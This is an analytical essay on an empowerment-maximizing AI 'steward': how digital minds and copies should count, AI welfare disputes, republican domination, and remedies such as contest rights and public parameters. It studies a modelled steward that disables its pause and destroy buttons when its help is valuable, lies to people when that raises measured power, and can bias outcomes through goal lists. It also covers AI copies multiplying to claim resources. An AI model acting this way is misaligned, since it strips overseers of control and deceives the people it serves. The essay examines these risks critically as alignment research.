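*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, argues that the paper confuses a single individual who outweighs us with a large group that collectively does. The distinction matters for the choice of rule. The inequality-averse total handles a single very powerful mind well, because that mind's penalty is almost zero and it has little claim to more, but it gives a large crowd of weak minds an overwhelming claim.

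### One mind copied a million times

Suppose a steward will divide 12 units of a resource between Ann and a digital mind named Iris, and each unit gives its recipient 1 bit of empowerment. Maximin and the inequality-averse total both give them 6 units each. Before the division, Iris copies herself until there are a million of her.

| How the steward treats the copies | Ann's bits | Each Iris's bits | All Irises' bits |
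|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Every copy has a full claim | 0.000012 | 0.000012 | Almost 12 |
| The copies share one claim | 6 | 0.000006 | 6 |

If every copy has a full claim, Ann loses nearly everything because Iris made copies overnight. The sum rule ranks all divisions equally here, but it would give everything to the copies if each got even slightly more than 1 bit from a unit. The formulas are not unfair to Ann as an individual, since the steward treats her exactly like each of the others.

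If a digital mind makes a million copies of itself, having them all share one claim removes the incentive to copy. This seems fair at first, when the copies are almost identical, but less fair a year later, when a million minds with different memories, friends and plans must live on one person's share.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would accept for humans. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit how many they made, or require parents to put up enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might make them share their voting power with their duplicates. Similar rules for Iris wouldn't discriminate against digital minds. The most attractive rule would require Iris to provide for her copies before she makes them, since this protects both Ann and the copies.

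A steward has more opportunity to abuse copying than Iris does, because it can choose which minds to create. Moret considers a system that satisfies all the beings it expects to exist after it acts, and warns that it could create huge numbers of minds whose wishes are easy to satisfy. Moret proposes consulting only beings that already exist, who would foresee that newcomers will soon have a say too. Measuring people's power in bits doesn't capture this foresight, so a steward that counted only existing people's power would also have to predict how it would treat them once it counted the newcomers too.

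Baum warns that copied AI systems could outweigh every biological population, but says that excluding them merely because they would win votes would resemble apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the black majority the vote. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which summarizes Baum's later paper, notes that people might also change an AI system's conclusions by altering the population through fertility policy or genocide; copying AI systems is a much faster way to alter it.

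### How many minds one model has

Real AI systems are harder to count than Iris. *From cacophony to hierarchy* lists several things that, according to the philosopher David Chalmers, we might be talking to when we talk to a chatbot: the model itself, the hardware running it, a thread (one conversation with its memory and context) or a virtual instance that persists across conversations. Chalmers favours virtual instances when one model generates all the responses, and threads when several models take turns. On either view, one popular model might be a great many minds.

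*Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares other answers. Register looks for coherent desires or values. Birch thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are physical implementations and single forward passes, in which the network runs once to produce the next fragment of text. Dung and Register would look at any concern systems have for their own welfare. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether an agent that launches seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network is one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but admits that behaviour can mislead, since two instances might act alike while pursuing different goals.

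The choice of what to count as one digital mind could change the steward's policy. Suppose that in one minute, a model runs on 1,000 servers, holds 100,000 conversations and makes 100 million forward passes. Each unit has 1 bit, whichever kind we count. The model serves a city of a million people with 8 bits each, for a total of 8 million bits and a combined penalty of about 3,900 (with ξ = 1).

| What counts as one mind | Number | Total bits | Total penalty |
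|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each server | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Each conversation | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Each forward pass | 100 million | 100 million | 50 million |

Under the sum rule, the city outweighs the AI unless forward passes count as minds. Under the inequality-averse total, the AI outweighs the city even if only its conversations count. If conversations are minds and the steward keeps counting the dead, each conversation that closes also adds a permanent penalty of 1. A service that closed 100,000 conversations a day would add more penalty in a year than the combined penalty for 8 billion people with 8 bits of empowerment each.

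Identical copies can also make the total misleading. Suppose a million copies each control one light, and all receive the same input, so they always make the same choice. If the steward calculates each copy's empowerment separately and adds up the results, the total is a million bits. Yet the lights are always either all on or all off, which is only 1 bit. Counting copies separately makes more sense once they can choose differently.

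Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids some of these problems by counting social and economic roles. If one model on one cluster of chips provides a hundred people with virtual friends, that counts as a hundred digital minds. Shiller estimates there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The estimate covers systems that look like candidates for moral consideration, and Shiller doesn't assume they are conscious.

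Shiller also gives systems a degree of "mindedness" by scoring five traits, such as stable goals and the ability to learn, from 1 to 3 and squaring the total. A system with a total of 10 is about twice as minded as one with 7, and the lowest possible total, 5, gives 11% of the maximum mindedness. If a steward used this as a moral weight, which Shiller doesn't propose, copying would still have a large effect, because a million copies of a system with the lowest score would count as much as about 111,000 systems with the highest.

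### When more power for AI means less for people

Giving an AI system more options can reduce human power even if nobody changes whose power counts. Suppose Ann has a button that reliably pauses her AI assistant. If the assistant gains the option to ignore the button, Ann can no longer count on being able to pause it. Much of people's control over AI consists of options like Ann's, which work only as long as the system can't refuse.

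Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot designed to empower people might, as a side effect, gain more power than they do, for instance by doing research and understanding findings that they couldn't. They question whether this is a problem as long as people gain too, but it becomes one when the robot's own power counts. If research gives people 1 bit of empowerment and the robot 10, the sum rule ranks the research above a teaching programme that gives people 5 bits and the robot none. The steward is itself an AI system, so under the sum rule, counting its own power would give it a reason to seek more. An inequality-averse steward would have less reason to, because it is already powerful, but it might still favour many weak copies of itself.

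Competition for resources makes the question harder. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds had an equal right to it and multiplied quickly, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit would also disadvantage humans, because the money that supports a human for one day might support a digital mind for a year.

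Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Advanced AI could create so much wealth that people would do very well on their tiny share, while the digital minds would lose almost nothing. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01% of it would equal all of today's economy. But the same split would leave people with little political control, since 0.01% of the votes decides very little however rich the voters are. Shulman and Bostrom see this risk, and consider creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. People's security would then depend on engineered preferences, and they ask whether it is acceptable to design a mind so that it will consent.

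### The current dispute over AI welfare

Some companies have begun to act before these questions are settled. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November. The rule covers only extreme cases and doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The rule restricts users but gives the models no share of power, so it resembles the protection suggested above for animals more than it resembles counting the models' empowerment in the total.

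Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's December 2026 report, he also thinks protecting their welfare is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. This prediction about training could be right even if the models do suffer. It is a stronger objection to teaching models to assert their interests than to asking users not to be cruel.

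Research on moral status doesn't settle whether digital minds should count. Shiller thinks that current systems are moral patients (beings with moral standing) only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in a way that isn't obvious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* warns that we could fail to recognize moral patients and create digital slaves that can suffer on an immense scale and that anyone is allowed to delete or retrain. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes a trade-off for designers. The more humanlike a system's mind is, the more likely it is to have standing, and so the more likely it is that controlling it would wrong it in familiar ways. But if a less humanlike system has standing, we might harm it in ways we wouldn't recognize.

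Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that several writers who favour a wider moral community have avoided the consequences of their views. They review books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, which each give reasons for much more concern for animals or AI systems but recommend fairly modest changes. Sebo, for example, argues that keeping humans around is probably a necessary first step toward helping insects. But that makes human survival a means to insects' welfare, so it justifies protecting humans only while they are useful for that purpose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave readers to choose between accepting that humanity should have a much lower priority and rejecting the principles that imply it.

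The insect calculations give extreme results because they add up claims across beings whose numbers have no limit, with weights that nobody can estimate. This suggests that adding up claims in this way is the first principle to doubt. The calculations don't show that an ant's pain is unimportant, or that a digital mind could never be our equal. A steward can reject that principle and still have a strong reason not to torture any of these beings.

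## Whether any rule stops a superintelligent steward from choosing winners

Even if the designers agree on who counts and the steward can measure everyone's power, critics could complain that it chooses winners, either because some people finish with far more power than others or because the losers can't contest its decisions. A rule can do a lot about the first complaint, since even a slight aversion to inequality rejects (8, 1, 0). The second is harder to answer, especially if the steward is superintelligent (far more capable than people at nearly everything), because people would then struggle to check or overrule it.

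### Why every rule selects somebody

Suppose the steward must bring about one of two outcomes, and Ann has more power in the first while Ben has more in the second. If a rule ranks one outcome higher, it favours one person's gain over the other's. If it ranks them equally, the choice has to depend on something outside the rule. Doing nothing also leads to one of the outcomes. A rule can also leave some outcomes unranked, as the no-one-worse-off test does, but then the baseline stays in place and favours whoever does well under it.

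The argument doesn't apply when nobody loses, as with the villagers' map. When someone does lose, it applies to parliaments and markets as much as to a steward, so it isn't an objection to stewards in particular. But rules can leave more or less discretion to whoever applies them. If a council gives each empty flat to whoever has waited longest, the rule still selects a winner, but the clerk can't choose who it is, and any applicant can check the dates.

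### Five inputs that change the result

A steward's formula looks like the waiting list, but its inputs are much harder to check than dates. The table gives one example of how each kind of input can change the result.

| Input | First setting | Second setting | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | (2, 2, 2) replaces (4, 3, 1) as the best allocation |
| Who counts | Only living people | Leo too, at 0 bits before his birth | Leo's birth becomes a gain instead of a loss |
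| Goals | One goal for Ben's evening at the cinema | Several goals, one for each row of seats | Ben loses options to Ann |
| Baseline | Status quo | No steward | Ben, not Ann, loses when the van alternates |
| Human behaviour | Ben chooses accurately (β = 3) | Ben often slips (β = 1) | Ben's best menu shrinks from about 19 options to 2 |

The first four examples come from earlier sections, and the last follows from Heitzig and Potham's formula for menus. If Ben makes mistakes often enough, adding even a third option lowers his individual power. A steward that thought Ben careless and Ann careful would therefore give him 2 options and her 19, and count this as the most empowering choice for each of them. Because Ben would never get a longer menu, he could not use one to show that the steward had misjudged him.

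Choices about these inputs can reverse many decisions. Suppose Ann, Ben and Tom could have (4, 3, 1) or (1, 3, 4) bits, which tie under the inequality-averse total. If the records list two versions of each of Tom's goals, he has one more bit in both outcomes. With ξ = 1, the total penalty is then 0.44 for the first outcome and 0.66 for the second, so the first is chosen and Ann gets the 4 bits. If the records split Ann's goals instead, the second is chosen and Tom gets the 4 bits.

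The same method works whenever Ann does better in one outcome and Ben in another. The steward can make Ann's outcome win by splitting everyone else's goals finely enough. Under the published formula, this shrinks their penalties towards zero, so only Ann's penalty matters. The formula treats everyone alike, so someone who inspected only the formula would find nothing wrong.

A formula limits a steward's discretion only if somebody else sets the inputs and can check them. Publishing parameters such as ξ would let anyone read their values, but most of the discretion would remain in the goal lists and the behaviour model. Hardly anyone could check a model of how billions of people behave.

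### What Heitzig and Potham expect of their own steward

Even with honest inputs, the inequality-averse total can reward conduct that many people would reject. Heitzig and Potham warn that their steward might mislead people about each other's behaviour if correct beliefs would make them less able to attain their goals, as when people who act on accurate expectations settle into a bad result.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben live behind a dyke that is safe only if both inspect it, and each skips the inspection when they expect the other to do it. The steward could falsely tell each that the other has stopped, and both would then inspect the dyke. If this raised each person's power from 3 bits to 4, aggregate power would rise by 1 bit (with ξ = 1), and the formula would count the lie as a gain.

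Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the steward for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its own model predicts. This would give the steward a reason to share its model. But somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be, and the penalty covers only people's beliefs about each other, so the steward could still mislead them about itself.

The steward might also gain more power than the people it helps. If people's power goes from 3 bits to 4 while the steward's goes from 10 to 20, aggregate power includes only the people's gain. The steward's lead matters because people much weaker than the steward will find it harder to contest what it does.

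### Pausing and destroying the steward

The most direct way to contest a steward's decisions is to switch it off. Heitzig and Potham model this with one person, whose power is y bits while the steward is helping and x bits otherwise. The steward can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button gives the person one more bit, since they can press it or not. At each step, the steward expects the person to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

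In most cases the steward disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the value of its help is too large. In a numerical example with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, if q isn't negligible, the steward enables only the pause button when p is below about 1/11. If it expects people to pause it more often than that, it disables both buttons.

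However, the proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the paper's own formula for aggregate power halves the penalty with each further bit (when ξ and η are 1). Under the formula, losing ten bits multiplies the penalty by 1,024, so the steward allows pausing only if p is below about one in a thousand. The table shows how the result depends on the value of the steward's help.

| Bits the steward's help adds | Pause button works if p is | Destroy button works if q is |
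|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any value | Below 0.17% |
| 2 | Below 34% | Below 0.07% |
| 3 | Below 14% | Below 0.03% |
| 10 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.0002% |

(These thresholds are calculated here with ξ and η at 1 and γ at 0.99. The last column assumes that the person hardly ever pauses the steward.)

The more useful the steward is, the less likely it is to let anyone stop it, and a superintelligent steward would presumably be very useful. Whether it leaves a person's stop button working also depends on its predictions. People who strongly object to its decisions are the most likely to press their buttons, which gives the steward a reason to disable them. The problem may be worse with a whole population, because one person pausing the steward would interrupt its help to everyone else.

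### Soft maximization, commitments and hedging

Heitzig and Potham propose three safeguards that bear on this problem. The first is soft maximization, in which the steward usually but not always takes the action with the highest score. It chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(bQ), where Q is the action's expected long-term score in bits and b sets how strongly the steward favours better actions. With b = 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, the steward is 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher than another.

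Soft maximization guards against errors in the scores and also works as a lottery for ties. If one action leads to (4, 3, 1) and another to (1, 3, 4), and they have the same score, the steward is equally likely to choose either. But the lottery is between actions, not outcomes, so if three tied actions lead to (4, 3, 1) and only one leads to (1, 3, 4), Ann gets the 4 bits three times out of four. Soft maximization also means that the steward sometimes chooses the worse action, without giving the person who loses out any more say in the decision. When two actions differ by one bit, it chooses the worse one about once in 33 decisions.

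The second safeguard is binding commitments. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple case, their steward does best by publicly committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. This helps people plan. If Ann knows that the lift will run, she can take a job on the tenth floor. But the commitment doesn't change who wins, because the policy is the same. The proof assumes one perfectly rational person, a steward that always takes the best action, and commitments that bind. The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy for a superintelligent steward.

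In a variant, the steward labels each of a limited number of buttons with a policy, and the person chooses one. The steward selects the set of policies that together best serve the person's possible goals. If a whole town shared the buttons, people whose goals none of the policies served would lose before anyone pressed a button.

As a third safeguard, the steward assumes a small chance at each step that it will be corrupted, meaning that it permanently turns into an agent that minimizes human power. Suppose that central control of a town's water pumps would give everyone 5 bits while the steward works properly and 0 bits if it is corrupted, while local control would give everyone 4 bits either way. A steward that ignored this risk would take over the pumps, but if we average the penalties with ξ = 1, central control is better only if the chance of corruption is below about 3%.

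Of the three, the hedge most limits what the steward could do to people, because it penalizes a dangerous amount of control. But the steward or its designers must estimate the chance of corruption, and a corrupted steward has a strong incentive to report a low chance.

### Power that depends on permission

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) sets out a republican view of freedom, which goes back to the Roman republic. On this view, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if it never does. Suppose an employer can fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets everyone speak freely at election time. Pettit thinks the worker has latitude but not liberty, because the worker can speak freely only with the employer's permission.

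In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a superintelligent system would dominate us even if it always acted in our interests, much as a kind owner still controls a pet. A guarantee that it would never want to harm us wouldn't be enough, because it would still be able to. If designers made it unable to want to harm us, they might also lock in a mistaken idea of our interests. Sparrow concludes that if research carries a real risk of producing superintelligence, that is a strong reason to halt it.

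Equality doesn't answer this objection. If a steward gives three people 2 bits each and could withdraw them tomorrow, it dominates all three equally.

Heitzig and Potham's measure misses the problem because it calculates what people can attain given the steward's expected conduct. Suppose there are two buildings, and Ann can enter any of eight rooms in each. In one she has her own key, and in the other the steward opens whichever door she asks for. If the steward is expected to keep opening the doors, the measure gives both buildings the same score, even though Ann depends on the steward in the second.

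| How one calculates Ann's power | Her own key | The steward opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Steward behaves as expected | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Steward refuses 10% of requests | 3 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Steward does the worst it can to the doors it controls | 3 bits | 0 bits |

These figures use ζ = 2 and assume that the steward can't interfere with Ann's key. The two buildings score equally in the first row. The second row detects unreliability, not domination, since Pettit's employer may be perfectly reliable. The third comes closest to the republican idea. But if a superintelligent steward could also take Ann's key, the worst case would be 0 bits in both buildings, and the measure would no longer help the steward choose between them.

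The 2025 version assumes that people expect the worst from the steward, but this doesn't solve the problem, because Heitzig and Potham still score people's power by what the steward will actually do. If Ann asks the steward to open doors despite her fears, she scores the same as if she had a key.

A distinction from Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows what the measure covers. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and one person can gain it without anyone losing it. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and where it is illegitimate, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Bales describes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

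- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build good lives.
- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

Bales assumes that the AI systems don't care about human flourishing and considers arguments for the most radical disempowerment speculative. A steward that raised human power would avoid most incapacitation, since bits measure power-to. It could still dominate people while their bits rose. It could also disenfranchise them, for instance if everyone had an excellent choice of homes, jobs and friends but the steward decided what kind of society they lived in.

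Some philosophers doubt that domination by a benevolent system would be so bad. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that Sparrow's reasoning would give us a reason to want God not to exist, because we couldn't overthrow God either. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument. Luck also quotes Pettit's earlier remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain an ideal republic.

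The comparison with a perfectly good God may show that domination can be worth accepting in return for something else, but not that domination is absent. Such a God is good by definition, whereas people would have to infer a steward's goodness from its training and past conduct.

### Whether institutions do the same

Defenders of a steward can reply that existing institutions also grant power conditionally. Ann has the right to vote only as long as her country's law grants it, and her lease holds only as long as the courts enforce it. If depending on someone else's decision is always domination, then Ann is already dominated, and a steward would change little.

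Pettit's answer is that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they control it together and each has a fair share in that control. He describes three kinds of power that they need to restrain:

- The state could force people to stay. A constitutional right to leave prevents this.
- It could single people out. General laws and independent courts prevent this.
- It could impose whatever general laws it liked. Elections, and the freedom to challenge decisions in courts, in the media and on the streets, limit this.

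When these controls work well, someone who loses out has good reason to put it down to bad luck. If the state builds a prison near Ben's house, he may be unhappy, but a properly working system would have reached the same decision without any ill will towards him.

A steward could satisfy some of these conditions, for example by letting people leave the area it manages, if there were anywhere else to go. An anonymous formula seems to stop it from singling people out, but split goal lists can bring favouritism back. If the steward also sets ξ and γ, it has much the same power as a state that can impose any general laws it likes.

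The larger problem is enforcement. Pettit distinguishes limits that citizens force on officials from limits that officials are only morally required to respect. A formula that the steward follows because of its training is closer to the second kind, unless people can make the steward comply. According to Sparrow, the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. That check works partly because governments need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and a superintelligent steward might need none of them.

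The reply is right that depending on others isn't always domination, but the steward could still dominate the people who depend on it. Conditional power is much safer when the people who depend on it can change the conditions.

The philosophers Tom Simpson and Niko Kolodny object that a people strong enough to check the state would itself dominate each citizen. Pettit replies that the people can act together only through ready-made procedures, such as elections and lawsuits, and that none of these lets them target one person. This suggests that a steward's overseers should be able to stop or reverse its decisions but not direct it. They could still abuse that power by threatening to stop the steward unless it favoured them.

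### Where each remedy moves the discretion

Since every rule selects somebody, a remedy can only change who or what does the selecting.

| Remedy | Who or what decides instead | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the parameters publicly | Voters or a legislature | Goal lists and behaviour models |
| Lotteries for ties | Chance | What counts as a tie |
| A right to contest | An independent panel | Whether the panel can understand the case |
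| Several stewards | The balance between them | Whether they fail or collude together |
| No steward | Governments, firms and individuals | Whether people can contest those decisions |

Public parameters are the easiest to arrange. Suppose three people know their places in the allocations from the first section and vote on ξ. The first wants (8, 1, 0), the second (4, 3, 1) and the third (2, 2, 2). In pairwise votes, (4, 3, 1) beats either alternative by two to one, so the majority would choose a ξ between about 0.09 and 1.27. The third person loses, but can see how and try to change the result at the next vote. But if the same people lose every time, voting gives them little protection, and they would also need a floor.

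A lottery is fairest when people have equal claims. Drawing lots between (4, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4) gives Ann and Tom the same chance of 4 bits without anyone favouring either. But exact ties are rare when the steward calculates power to several decimal places. The designers could treat scores within a tenth of a bit as tied, but that adds another parameter. Somebody other than the steward should also decide which outcomes enter the draw, so that the steward can't enter the same outcome three times.

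A right to contest addresses the second complaint most directly. If the steward plans to take away Tom's last choice, Tom could suspend the decision until an independent panel hears his case. The panel must be able to reverse the decision. It must also be able to gather its own evidence, because a steward that misleads people when doing so raises the total could mislead the panel too. Appeals cause delay, and other people can lose options as a result, so the right makes most sense for large or irreversible losses.

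Several stewards could restrain each other. Bales suggests that AI systems that care about people might build institutions limiting what other systems can do to them, and that people might ally with some systems against others. If three stewards each have an independent 1% chance of failing, all three fail in only one case in a million. If they are copies of one model, they may well all fail together, which would happen in 1% of cases. Stewards that serve different people could also harm bystanders, as Yang and colleagues' assistants did.

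Without a steward, existing institutions make the decisions, and they also choose winners, often badly. Society would also miss gains that would have left nobody worse off. But where people can now replace whoever decides, they keep that ability.

Designers could also try to build a steward that always accepts shutdown, unlike Heitzig and Potham's, which would often disable its shutdown buttons. Such a steward would be much easier to contest, but only for people who can order a shutdown. If only Maya can order one and the steward's plan favours her, Tom still cannot stop it.
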